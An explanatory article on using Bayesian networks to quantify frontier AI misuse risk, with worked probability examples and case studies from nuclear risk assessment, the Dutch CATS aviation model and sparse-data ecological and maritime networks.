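# Bayesian Networks in AI Risk Management: Their Limitations and the Record from Other Fields

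## What a Bayesian network is and why it was proposed for AI risk

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, together with the probabilities that link them. Analysts use these networks to estimate how likely an outcome is and to revise the estimate as new evidence arrives. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the method its modern form in the 1980s, and specialists in medical diagnosis, fault detection, insurance and intelligence analysis adopted it. In 2025 and 2026, a few research groups began to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at the time. They wanted to use an AI model's test results to estimate the harm its release might cause, especially through cyberattacks.

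The probabilities in a Bayesian network are usually degrees of belief. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, distinguishes the physical probability that a coin lands heads from a person's degree of belief that it will. Measuring a degree of belief doesn't require repeated trials. In one of his examples, a sugar cube thrown onto a wet surface changes shape a little with every throw, so no two throws are identical, yet a person can still assign a probability to the next one. A cyberattack carried out with a newly released AI model is a similar case. Degrees of belief let an analyst put a number on something that has never happened, which is a large part of the method's appeal. However, two well-informed people can start from different numbers, and the rules of probability don't determine who is right.

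### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each node in the network represents an uncertain quantity and has a list of possible states, such as yes and no, or low, medium and high. An arrow from node A to node B makes A a parent of B and means that the probabilities of B's states depend on the state of A. Following the arrows can never lead from a node back to itself, which makes the diagram a directed acyclic graph.

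Every node also has a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has a single set of probabilities, called its prior, which represents what the analyst believes before seeing any evidence. When the analyst enters an observation, software uses Bayes' rule to recalculate the probabilities of all the other nodes. The revised probabilities are called posteriors.

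The arrows that are missing matter as much as the ones that are there. A Bayesian network rests on an independence assumption, which *Exploiting Qualitative Knowledge in the Learning of Conditional Probabilities of Bayesian Networks* (2013) puts this way: given the states of its parents, a node is independent of all its non-descendants, that is, of every node that cannot be reached from it by following the arrows. Under that assumption the joint probability, the probability of one complete combination of states, breaks up into a product with one factor for each node:

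P(x1, ..., xn) = ∏ P(xi | parents of xi)

*Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2010) calls this the chain rule for Bayesian networks. The rule makes the method practical because an analyst only has to fill in small local tables. Multiplying their entries gives the probability of every combination, and any question about the nodes can then be answered by adding up the probabilities of the combinations that fit it.

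### An example with three nodes

The following example network uses invented numbers. Node G represents whether a particular AI model gives novices real help with cyberattacks, and its prior probability is 0.10. Node E represents whether an evaluation flags the model as dangerous, which has probability 0.8 if the model does help novices and 0.2 if it does not. Node H represents whether a successful attack occurs within a year. Its probability is 0.05 if the model helps novices and 0.01 if it does not, since attacks also happen without AI. Arrows run from G to E and from G to H.

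The chain rule gives P(G, E, H) = P(G) × P(E | G) × P(H | G). The probability that the model helps novices, the evaluation flags it and an attack follows is therefore 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.004. Before anyone runs the evaluation, the probability of an attack is

P(H) = 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.014, or 1.4%.

Now suppose that the evaluation flags the model. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a correct flag by the probability of any flag:

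P(G | E) = (0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31.

The same step is easier to see in odds. A flag is four times as probable if the model helps novices (0.8) as if it does not (0.2). This likelihood ratio of four turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into posterior odds of 4 to 9, which puts the probability of G at about 0.31. The estimate for an attack, H, therefore rises from 1.4% to about 2.2% (0.31 × 0.05 + 0.69 × 0.01). The same arithmetic applies to other observations.

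| What the analyst has observed | Probability that the model helps novices | Probability of an attack within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 1.4% |
| The evaluation flags the model | 0.31 | 2.2% |
| The evaluation does not flag it | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| An attack has happened | 0.36 | (observed) |
| A flag, and then an attack | 0.69 | (observed) |

Even after a flag, the model in this example probably gives novices no real help, because harmless models are so much more common to begin with that false alarms outnumber correct flags. A different prior would give a different answer.

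The rows with an attack in them show reasoning that goes against the arrows, from an effect back to its cause. Neil, Fenton and Nielson (2000), in *Building large-scale Bayesian networks*, illustrate this with a textbook story about Sherlock Holmes. Holmes hears that his burglar alarm has gone off and sets out for home. On the way, the car radio reports a small earthquake. Earthquakes can set off the alarm, so burglary now looks much less likely and he goes back to work. The network has arrows from burglary and earthquake to alarm. Once the alarm has sounded, news about one cause changes the probability of the other. People often reason this way, but a simple checklist of risk factors cannot reproduce it.

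The example has no arrow from E to H, which means it assumes that the flag provides no further information about attacks once we know whether the model helps novices. This is questionable, because a developer who sees a flag may restrict access or add safeguards, which would make attacks less likely. Representing this effect would require an arrow from E to H, and the table for H would then need four probabilities instead of two.

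### How the tables grow, and how analysts fill them

A node with two states and n two-state parents needs 2^n probabilities, one for each combination of parent states, so each added parent doubles the number. Three parents require 8 probabilities, five require 32, and ten require 1,024. If the node and its ten parents all have three states, there are 59,049 combinations of parent states. Each combination needs two probabilities, because the third follows from the other two, so the table needs 118,098.

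A network with few arrows still saves a lot of work overall. A table of every combination of ten yes-or-no quantities needs 1,023 probabilities, whereas a network of the same quantities in which no node has more than three parents needs at most 80. The difficulty arises at nodes that combine many influences. In a risk model, these tend to be the nodes people care about most, since a successful attack depends on the attacker's skill, the target's defences, the AI model's abilities and other factors. Neil and colleagues call it infeasible to obtain the numbers from an expert for graphs with many such combinations.

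An analyst can reduce the number of probabilities needed by sorting ten parents into two groups of five and giving each group a yes-or-no summary node. This lowers the count from 1,024 to 68 (32 for each summary node and 4 for the final one). Another method, the noisy-OR, assumes that each parent can cause the effect on its own, with its own probability and independently of the others. It needs only one number for each parent, and usually one more for causes outside the model. Both methods add an assumption about how the world works, which may be false. For example, a noisy-OR would miss two weak influences that are dangerous only in combination.

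The numbers can come from records, experiments, experts or a mixture. Heckerman describes a standard way of combining them, in which the analyst treats an expert's estimate as worth a number of imagined observations, called its equivalent sample size. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that an expert puts the evaluation's chance of catching a harmful model at 0.8 and counts this judgement as worth ten observations, eight flags and two misses. Testers then try the evaluation on five models known to be harmful, and it flags two. The combined estimate is (8 + 2) / (10 + 5), or 0.67. If the expert's judgement had counted as a hundred observations, the same tests would have lowered the estimate only to 0.78. With so few tests, the result depends largely on the weight given to the expert.

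### Fault trees, event trees and Monte Carlo sampling

Safety engineers had quantitative methods well before Bayesian networks existed, and the case for using networks in AI risk rests partly on criticisms of these older methods. A fault tree begins with a failure, such as damage to a reactor core, and works back through AND and OR gates to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An event tree works forward from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails, until every branch ends in an outcome. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use the two together on a large scale.

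Both kinds of tree are simplest when the events in them are independent, an assumption that fits AI misuse poorly. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, observe that an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs both steps and that each succeeds 10% of the time. If the steps were independent, both would succeed 1% of the time. Suppose instead that both depend on a single parent node, the strength of the AI model. The model is strong with probability 0.1 and weak otherwise, and each step succeeds 55% of the time with a strong model and 5% of the time with a weak one. Each step still succeeds 10% of the time overall, but both succeed together 3.25% of the time, more than three times as often as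 before. An engineer can also add a common cause to a fault tree as a separate event, so the network's advantage is smaller than its advocates sometimes suggest. Still, a network makes shared causes easy to draw, allows more than two states per node, and updates every node at once when evidence comes in.

Monte Carlo sampling, by contrast, is a method of calculation that does not commit the analyst to a particular diagram. The analyst gives each input a range of plausible values with probabilities attached, a computer draws a value for each input many thousands of times, and the results form a distribution of possible outcomes. The basic method treats the inputs as independent unless the analyst specifies how they vary together. With ten inputs, there are 45 pairs to consider. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume independence.

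Bayesian networks and sampling can therefore be used together. A computer can draw samples from a network by starting at the nodes without parents and following the arrows. In the three-node example, about 26,000 of 100,000 simulated years would contain a flag, and about 580 of those would also contain an attack, which is the same 2.2% as before. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, represents its attack scenarios as a Bayesian network and then samples from it.

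Researchers disagree about whether Bayesian networks handle scarce data better than Monte Carlo simulation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that Monte Carlo simulation typically requires established historical data, while Bayesian networks can give meaningful results without much of it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists Monte Carlo simulation among the remedies for scarce data, because expert judgement can supply the input distributions. Touzet and colleagues have the stronger argument, since either method can use expert judgement where data are missing, and bad judgement will make the results of either unreliable. A Bayesian network adds an explicit account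 of how the quantities depend on one another and a consistent rule for revising their estimates, but it cannot make up for missing evidence.

### Why analysts want such models for frontier AI

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out when a model needs stronger precautions. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), these frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the risk itself. A typical threshold is the ability to automate an attack or to give "meaningful" help to an unskilled attacker. Jackson and colleagues criticise such wording at length in their Berkeley paper.

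For aviation, by contrast, Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or roughly once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A regulator can compare an estimated failure rate with that limit, but can't do the same with a score on a hacking test, because the score doesn't measure how often anything goes wrong in the world.

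In the three-node example, a capability threshold uses only E. It records that the evaluation has flagged the model, and it may trigger a precaution. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. To estimate the probability of H, an analyst must also estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how well their targets defend themselves. The example reduces all of this to two invented numbers, 0.05 and 0.01, whereas a serious network would spread it over many nodes. The analyst can then calculate an expected loss. If a successful attack did $500 million of damage, the flag would raise the expected loss from about $7 million to about $11 million a year, and a regulator could compare that with a stated limit.

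Regulation has added some urgency, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to model risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define the phrase. Bayesian networks are one candidate. They can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and they can represent an attack in several stages where each stage depends on the success of the one before. Drawing the diagram may be useful even if nobody fills in the probability tables, because people have to write down how they think harm would come about and where they lack evidence.

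Some experts at the workshop doubted that the available data could justify complex models, and worried that finer detail would only give "a false sense of accuracy". In the Berkeley paper, Jackson and colleagues respond partly by pointing to networks for ship collisions, chemical accidents and ecological damage, where records are also thin. They argue that the gap between those fields and AI may be smaller than people think. This argument depends on how well the earlier networks worked, which their publication alone does not show.

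### Structure, numbers and checking

*Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) formally defines a Bayesian network as a pair consisting of a structure, or diagram, and the set of probabilities that goes with it. Either or both can be wrong without the network's builders ever finding out, so it makes sense to ask whether each is right and whether anyone can check.

A network's structure is its choice of nodes, states and arrows, and data alone cannot always determine it. Neil and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a hand out of a window to judge the temperature. An arrow from outside temperature to cold hand can represent exactly the same probabilities as an arrow from cold hand to outside temperature, so records of the two could not show which arrow is right. Either arrow works for prediction, but the direction matters a great deal when somebody wants to know what an intervention would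 achieve, because warming the hand will not change the temperature outside. Much of AI risk management consists of interventions, such as safeguards or limits on access, and to model these the arrows have to follow real causes. The network also cannot contain loops, so a basic network can represent attackers and defenders responding to each other only if the analyst makes a separate copy of the nodes for each period, which requires extra tables.

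The accuracy of the numbers depends partly on how the experts arrived at them. Heckerman describes one technique that uses a wheel of fortune with a shaded area. The expert says whether the event is more or less likely than the wheel stopping in the shade, and the analyst adjusts the area until the two seem equally likely. Heckerman does not worry much about precision, since few decisions depend on the difference between 0.601 and 0.599. Accuracy is harder, because a recent experience or the wording of a question can shift an expert's answer. Such errors can be large. In the three-node example, the attack estimate after a flag is roughly proportional to the two probabilities in the table for H, so doubling both would roughly double the estimate.

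Frontier AI looks weakest on checking risk models against outcomes. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that a model cannot be shown to be valid until it has been tested against outcomes, and that AI risk models are built to help avoid the very outcomes that would test them. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, the records seldom show whether AI played a part. Murray and colleagues note a partial exception in biological weapons, where the absence of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the estimates.

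Some weaker checks are still possible. An analyst can vary each input to see which ones change the result, test any part of the network for which data exist, or compare networks that different teams have built for the same risk. Doubt about an input matters less if varying it barely changes the result. Agreement between teams is some evidence for the result, but weaker evidence if they all consulted the same experts and read the same incident reports.

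## Nuclear power and aviation: modelling human error

SaferAI cites nuclear power as a precedent for quantifying AI risk, but the nuclear industry's first large risk model, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), used fault trees and event trees rather than a Bayesian network. Engineers turned to Bayesian networks much later, mainly to model human operators as well as machines. Aviation researchers did so for the same reason, and in the Netherlands they built one of the most ambitious networks in any safety field.

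### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress about the study in August 1972. It wanted a basis for recommending changes to the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in January 1975, published the final report that October. In its press release, the NRC claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that a person living near one had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed in a reactor accident. At that rate, a million people living near reactors would suffer an average of one death every 5,000 years, so no operating record could confirm or refute the figure.

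After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement setting out the group's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The reviewers could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that its error bounds, the ranges meant to contain the true values, were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, questionable statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures, such as a loss of electric power that disables two backup pumps at once. An analyst who leaves out such a shared cause will report a probability that is too low, and probably a range that is too narrow.

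The group was harsher about the study's public presentation. Lewis told the commission that the executive summary was a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should never have been attached to the report. The study's staff had also evaded some sound criticisms of the draft, and the text was so unclear that outside reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning. The group still credited the study with mapping many accident sequences for the first time, and called fault and event trees the best tool available when backed by adequate data.

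The NRC accepted all of this on 18 January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. In the same statement, it supported making wider use in its own decisions of probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for such studies. The distinction between rejecting the estimate and supporting the method was easy to miss. A few days later, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* reported that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of a report claiming that the risks were minimal.

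Under the instructions that Hendrie enclosed, the NRC's staff could use the methods to compare two designs or to rank accident sequences by importance. They could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a deliberately cautious analysis. Comparisons are safer because an error that affects both designs equally cancels out. If two designs each look ten times safer than they are, the analyst will still pick the better one. But the comparison can mislead if the error affects one design more than the other, for instance because one relies more heavily on its operators. A risk threshold for AI would need an absolute probability, the kind of estimate that the NRC trusted least.

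### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor began to lose coolant. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The Reactor Safety Study had drawn attention to small losses of coolant and to human error while regulators concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The study's supporters could fairly claim that the accident vindicated its way of searching for dangerous sequences of events.

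A single accident is weak evidence of how often a rare event happens, so this one did not vindicate the study's probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reactors had run for a total of 500 reactor-years by then. If core damage happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, the probability of exactly one such accident in that time is about 30%. If it happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, the probability is just under 5%. The accident is therefore about six times as probable under the higher rate, but someone who had started out thinking the lower rate ten times as plausible would still consider the lower rate more likely. The accident also did not test the study's low estimates of deaths, because the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

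Three Mile Island also exposed a type of mistake that the standard analysis mostly left out. Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2015), in *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification*, class it as an error of commission, an inappropriate action that makes a situation worse. Standard risk assessments concentrate on errors of omission, such as failing to open a valve when the procedure requires it. Omissions fit easily into a fault tree because the procedure lists the steps someone might miss. No similar list exists of the wrong actions a person might take, and whether someone takes one depends on what they believe at the time.

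Podofillini and his colleagues used a database of 26 operating events that includes an estimate of the probability of the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island. The analyst rated the situation on eight factors. Among other things, the operators had no good cues to check their diagnosis, they were under time pressure, and their action seemed beneficial. These ratings led to an estimated 27% chance of the error under those conditions. If that is right, the error was a fairly likely response to a bad situation, and a plant could make it less likely by changing the situation. However, the 27% is a judgement made in hindsight, because nobody had observed many crews in the same position.

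### Why human error called for networks

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make particular mistakes, such as leaving a valve closed after a test. Analysts usually start with performance shaping factors, which include the time available, the clarity of the instructions and the number of tasks a person must do at once. These factors can amplify or offset one another. Time pressure, for example, may matter much more in a complicated task than in a simple one. According to Podofillini and colleagues, however, analysts often assume that the joint effect of the factors is the sum of their separate effects.

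Fault trees have another difficulty with influences of this kind. *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009), the Netherlands Ministry of Transport, Public Works and Water Management's final report on the Dutch aviation model, contrasts a power failure with flawed training of maintenance staff. A power failure stops several components at once, so an engineer can add it to a tree as an event. Bad training instead makes mistakes more likely in several places, which is hard to represent in a tree where each event either happens or does not. In a network, training can be a node with many levels and an arrow to each kind of mistake it affects.

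Groth and Swiler, in *Use of limited data to construct Bayesian networks for probabilistic risk assessment*, make a similar case for nuclear plants. They describe traditional risk models as very effective for complex hardware but too rigid for human error, ageing parts, digital control systems and failures with a common cause. Their project at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, aimed to develop networks from sparse data. They demonstrated the approach by using available data to inform a network for human reliability analysis in nuclear plants. Such a demonstration shows that the network can be built, but does not show that its probabilities are accurate.

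By 2015 there was enough work of this kind to review. Podofillini and colleagues examined 26 studies from 2006 to 2013, most of them about nuclear power, oil and gas, or aviation. They found five groups of application:

- management and organisational factors, such as the quality of training or supervision;
- interactions among performance shaping factors;
- dependence between errors, where one mistake makes another more likely;
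- extensions of existing methods of human reliability analysis;
- situation assessment, meaning how operators work out what is going on.

The review also found gaps in how researchers obtained their probabilities. Most used data for some probability tables and expert judgement for the rest, and seldom combined the two in a single table. Methods for combining them, such as Heckerman's equivalent sample size, had long existed, so the problem was mainly that researchers did not use them. Researchers also tended to ask experts for the entries of a table one at a time, which tires the experts and makes it hard for anyone else to trace the reasons for a particular number.

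The structure of these networks could be just as hard to trace. Zwirglmaier (2016), in *Reliability analysis with Bayesian networks*, observes that engineers often choose the nodes and arrows in a rather improvised way. He instead derived a network from the psychological literature for one specific failure, in which a control-room crew misreads critical data. He first diagrammed the causes in detail, then simplified the diagram so that experts could quantify it, and finally combined their estimates with data. He took the failure from a method that the NRC was developing for its own analyses, so the network had a definite task. It covered only one way for a crew to fail, which suggests how much work it would take to model them all.

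### Filling a table from its corners

One remedy for long tables is to ask experts about a few extreme cases and calculate the rest. Podofillini and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two factors, the quality of the equipment's interface and the complexity of the task. The interface has four states and the task has three, giving twelve combinations. For each of the four extreme combinations, experts provide a probability distribution over five levels of human error. Level 1 is an error probability below about 1 in 3,000, level 5 is one above about 1 in 3, and each level between them covers a tenfold range. The analyst fits a bell curve to each of the experts' distributions, then calculates the other eight by changing the curve's centre and width in equal steps from one extreme to the next.

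The centres of the twelve curves in their example are as follows. Only the numbers marked with an asterisk come from experts.

| Task | Very helpful interface | Normal interface | Poor interface | Misleading interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 1.2* | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8* |
| Normal | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Very complex | 3.5* | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.7* |

The method cuts the experts' work by two thirds, and the table is easy to audit because anyone can see which numbers the experts supplied. The other eight cells depend on the analyst's assumption that errors become more common in equal steps. If a poor interface were nearly as dangerous as a misleading one, the table would not show it. In the last column, errors are slightly less likely in a very complex task than in a very simple one, probably because of noise in the experts' answers.

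Podofillini and colleagues acknowledge that validation is a problem because "anything goes within the anchors", where the anchors are the corner cases. The number of corner cases also doubles with each added factor, so the method only delays the growth of the tables.

They also built a network for errors of commission from the same 26 events, which include Three Mile Island. Its estimates generally rose with those in the database, and the database values fell within its 90% prediction ranges, although it was less accurate at the extremes. The result is encouraging, but the test was limited because the events had helped to shape the network and the values it had to match were analysts' estimates. In nuclear power, at least, researchers can get better data over time by watching crews in simulators. Podofillini and colleagues mention several efforts to collect such data, but they expect the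 need for expert judgement to remain as great.

### The Dutch aviation model

In October 1992 a Boeing 747 freighter crashed into an apartment building in Amsterdam. The city's airport, Schiphol, was planning to expand, and its growth was already the subject of a fierce political debate, according to *Further development of a Causal model for Air Transport Safety (CATS)* (Ale, Bellamy and colleagues, 2009). In 2001 the Dutch parliament demanded a causal model that would show that more air traffic need not mean a greater potential for disaster. Early results showed that a model of aviation alone could not settle this, because the danger to people on the ground also depends on how many live there. The government relaxed the requirement in 2003, and the project turned to the safety of the flights.

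A consortium led by Delft University of Technology built the model, known as CATS, between 2005 and 2008. Roelen, Wever and colleagues had developed a forerunner for the Dutch and US aviation authorities, described in *Aviation causal model using Bayesian Belief Nets to quantify management influence* (2003). The finished version of CATS has about 1,400 nodes and 5,000 arrows, which its builders assembled from three kinds of diagram.

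The builders began with 33 event sequences, each of which follows one type of trouble from its start to an accident or a safe recovery. In one sequence, a pilot loses track of the aircraft's position and motion. The builders estimated from accident data that this happens about once in 12 million flights, and that the crew then fails to keep control 38% of the time. Multiplying the two gives one crash from this cause in about 31 million flights. A fault tree breaks down the event at each branching point into its causes, which include a human action in more than 100 places. At each of these places, the builders attached one of three smaller networks, which estimate the error probabilities of flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians.

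Finally, they converted everything into a single Bayesian network. This was possible because a fault-tree gate can be represented as a node whose state follows from its parents by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, has a probability table that contains only zeros and ones. In the combined network, a condition such as crew fatigue could affect several kinds of accident at once.

### Correlations from a handful of experts

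Ordinary probability tables would have made the human performance networks unmanageable. In the flight crew network, for instance, five nodes feed into the crew error node. If each had three states, the table would have to cover 243 combinations. Most of the quantities, such as hours flown, are also continuous, and dividing them into three states would lose information.

The Delft mathematicians therefore used a different kind of network, which they describe in the *EEMCS final report for the causal modeling for air transport safety* (2008). Each node has a distribution over a continuous range of values, and each arrow has a rank correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how strongly two quantities tend to rise and fall together. When a node has several parents, its correlation with each parent after the first is conditional on the earlier parents. The flight crew network has 13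 variables and needs only 13 correlations.

The analysts derive a correlation from how often two quantities are above their medians at the same time. If training and error rates were unrelated, both would be above their medians in a quarter of cases. A smaller share implies that better training goes with fewer errors. Where records are insufficient, experts estimate the share. The method requires few numbers, but each correlation describes only a general tendency. If tiredness did no harm up to a certain point and then a great deal, a single correlation could easily obscure that threshold.

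The Netherlands Ministry of Transport, Public Works and Water Management report includes a small example of how the parts work together. Training has a correlation of −0.7 with the error probability, and fatigue has a correlation of 0.4 given training. The average error probability is about 0.9%. If the analyst fixes training at 150 hours over three years, the average falls to about 0.4%. The error node then feeds into a fault tree in which the system fails if either of two subsystems breaks down and its operator fails to recover the situation. The same change in training cuts the average probability of system failure from 5.9 to 2.8 in 10,000. An ordinary fault tree could calculate this last step but could not show how training affects both operators at once.

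The results depend heavily on the experts who supplied the correlations. In a preliminary run based on two experts, the probability of a particular landing error fell from 1.25% to 0.33% when the analyst assumed a very experienced captain and first officer. The final crew network and the air traffic controller network each used five experts, but only one person agreed to take part for maintenance. The builders said the elicitation procedure needs 25 experts for reliable results. They called five barely enough and one insufficient, but still used the maintenance network.

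The need to measure every factor also changed what CATS modelled. It uses rainfall to represent weather, the number of days since a pilot's last course to represent training, and a difference in mother tongue between the two pilots to represent poor communication. The crew network omits the quality of procedures because the builders could not find a good way to measure it. CATS also has no separate factor for safety culture, which many people in aviation regard as crucial, because nobody could define it precisely enough for two experts to mean the same thing by it. A Bayesian network can include soft factors in principle, but CATS included the ones that were easy to quantify.

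### Accident records and the trail behind each number

The builders of the aviation model had much more evidence than most fields could provide. They had an international database of about 35,000 accidents and incidents, airlines' safety reports and reports of equipment faults. They also used data from trained observers who sit in the cockpit during ordinary flights and note the mistakes crews make and correct. These observations matter because accident files alone can't show how often the same mistake does no harm. Without that information, a mistake involved in half of all crashes could be very dangerous or just very common.

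Even so, the records had large gaps. Only a few percent of the database's reports on aircraft flown into the ground mentioned the status of the ground-proximity warning system, an obvious thing to record. The model's builders had to go back to the original accident investigations for many details. They hoped airlines and regulators would learn from the gaps what to record in future, so that later versions of the model could replace guesses with data.

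The model needed a few thousand numbers, and a separate database records the origin and quality of each one. Colours on the diagrams show whether a number comes directly from counts of events, from the causes found in past accidents, from other numbers in the model, or from expert judgement. A critic can therefore find the weakest inputs without redoing the analysis, which was hard to do with WASH-1400. Documenting inputs this way may be the easiest practice for AI risk modellers to copy, because it requires discipline rather than better data.

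### How far anyone could check the model

The builders worked out each fault tree twice, from the top down and from the bottom up, and then implemented it again as a network to see whether the answers agreed. These checks catch slips in arithmetic and logic, but they can't reveal a missing cause or a mistaken correlation, because the same mistake would appear in every version.

The builders adjusted the model until its totals agreed with the historical accident rate, so it mainly divided a known total among possible causes. This adjustment left no independent set of accidents for validation, and the builders postponed both case studies and comparisons with other models. They did show example calculations to experts in their advisory groups, who found no real anomalies.

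A model can match the historical accident rate and still give bad advice about what to change. Two versions of CATS could both reproduce the past rate, one attributing many of the crashes to fatigue and the other to poor training. If nothing changed, their forecasts for next year would be the same, but they would recommend different measures. The builders of CATS recognised that errors in the dependencies could distort the predicted effects of interventions. They also found that differences of a factor of 1.5 at successive layers of management could build up to orders of magnitude; six such layers multiply the result by about eleven. Like the NRC thirty years earlier, they considered their model strongest for comparing options and advised caution about its absolute values. They could at least calibrate it against an accident rate, which would not be possible for a model of catastrophic AI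 misuse.

### What became of it

The team held 16 interviews with prospective users from its expert and advisory groups. An important response in the first round was that the model's goal was unclear. The interviewees wanted a tool for large, strategic decisions and did not want a black box. Later the ministry told the team to spend no more on discussions with users outside the pilot sessions. It also dropped a planned comparison of costs and benefits because nobody had data on what the safety measures would cost, so CATS could estimate how much a measure would reduce risk but not whether the measure was worth its cost.

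The ministry nevertheless wanted to use CATS to direct safety inspections towards the greatest risks. The builders suggested using it at first as one additional input to decisions. They expected progress to be slow, since a comparable model for chemical plants had taken about 20 years to go from conception to Dutch law.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had contributed research to the Dutch project, was developing its own causal model. Groth (2008) describes a design with 31 event sequences, supported by fault trees and Bayesian networks, for the FAA's programme of safety oversight. The two models share much of their approach, but they were developed in parallel, as the American work was under way before the Dutch team finished. CATS also appears in the list of terms of ASCOS, a later European project on certifying new aviation systems. Researchers evidently still knew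 of the model, but neither that mention nor the ministry's plans show that it ever changed a safety decision.

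## Ship collisions, chemical plants and ecosystems: modelling with few records

The Dutch aviation model drew on about 35,000 accident and incident reports. In their Berkeley paper, Jackson and colleagues cite precedents from fields with far fewer records, where they say researchers have used Bayesian networks "effectively". Their main examples are one study each of river fish, passenger ships and chemical plants. How much these examples support using Bayesian networks for AI risk depends on where the numbers came from and what the researchers checked them against.

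### Native fish in an Australian river

The fish study had a fair amount of field data, although Jackson and colleagues say it showed that a network can turn expert judgement into a risk assessment even when field data are "non-existent". Pollino, Woodberry and colleagues (2007), in *Parameterisation and evaluation of a Bayesian network for use in an ecological risk assessment*, treat it as a weakness that many environmental networks had relied on expert knowledge alone. They wanted to combine experts' estimates with measurements.

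The network covers the Goulburn River catchment in Victoria, where native fish have declined over the past century. Managers needed to know what conditions would sustain the fish. The two final nodes represent the abundance and diversity of native fish one or five years ahead. The nodes that feed into them describe water quality, river flow, physical habitat and the fish population's potential to recover.

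By 2005 the team had 949 cases, built around fish surveys at 23 sites. One site had only 3 cases and another had 272. The team filled some probability tables from measurements and others from experts' estimates. For 13 nodes it started with the experts' estimates, weighted them with an equivalent sample size and updated them with the data.

The team set these weights by trial and error. They raised the weight of the experts' figures if the data changed a table in a way that looked unrealistic, and lowered it if the data changed almost nothing. In the last trial, the experts' table for water quality counted as 24 imagined observations and the one for physical habitat as only one. The procedure is orderly and easy to document, but it limits how far the data can shift the tables from the experts' figures, because the team responds to a surprising result by giving the data less weight. That may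 be sensible when a site has three surveys, but it means that agreement between the finished tables and the experts is no evidence that the experts were right.

The team also held back a random fifth of the cases as a test. The network was wrong about future abundance in 5.8% of them and never wrong about future diversity. The researchers attributed these low error rates to a lack of variety in the data. If 94 of every 100 surveys found few fish, for instance, a model that always predicted few fish would be wrong 6% of the time. A random split also puts cases from the same site in both the training and test sets, so the test could not measure how well the network would predict outcomes on an unfamiliar river, or on the Goulburn after a change in how the dams release water.

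The team accepted the network as a prototype for use in risk assessment but said it still needed field tests before and after changes in management. The university's record of the paper lists 404 citations, so the method has clearly interested other researchers, but citations are not evidence that its predictions about the fish were correct. The study is a good precedent for combining expert judgement with patchy data, but it can't support the claim that networks work without data, because the team never tried to build one that way.

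### Ships running aground in the Adriatic

Vojković, Kuzmanić Skelin and colleagues had much less data for *The Development of a Bayesian Network Framework with Model Validation* (2021), which examines the factors that lead small passenger ships to run aground off Croatia. Jackson and colleagues mention the study when discussing ship collisions, but its network covers only groundings. *Weight of Evidence Approach to Maritime Accident Risk Assessment Based on Bayesian Network Classifier* (2021) models collisions of similar ships.

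The ships are under 70 metres long and carry at most 250 passengers. They sail mainly between April and October and often anchor in shallow water near tourist sights. They have had few accidents, which leaves modellers with little data. The network has 30 nodes, one for the grounding itself and 29 for factors.

| Source | Number of factors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Croatian ministry statistics and a traffic study | 9 | Season, visibility, wind force |
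| A 2003 study by the ship certification company DNV, in two cases together with experts | 12 | Stress, safety culture, human error |
| Experts alone | 8 | Use of radar, maintenance, sailing in shallow water |

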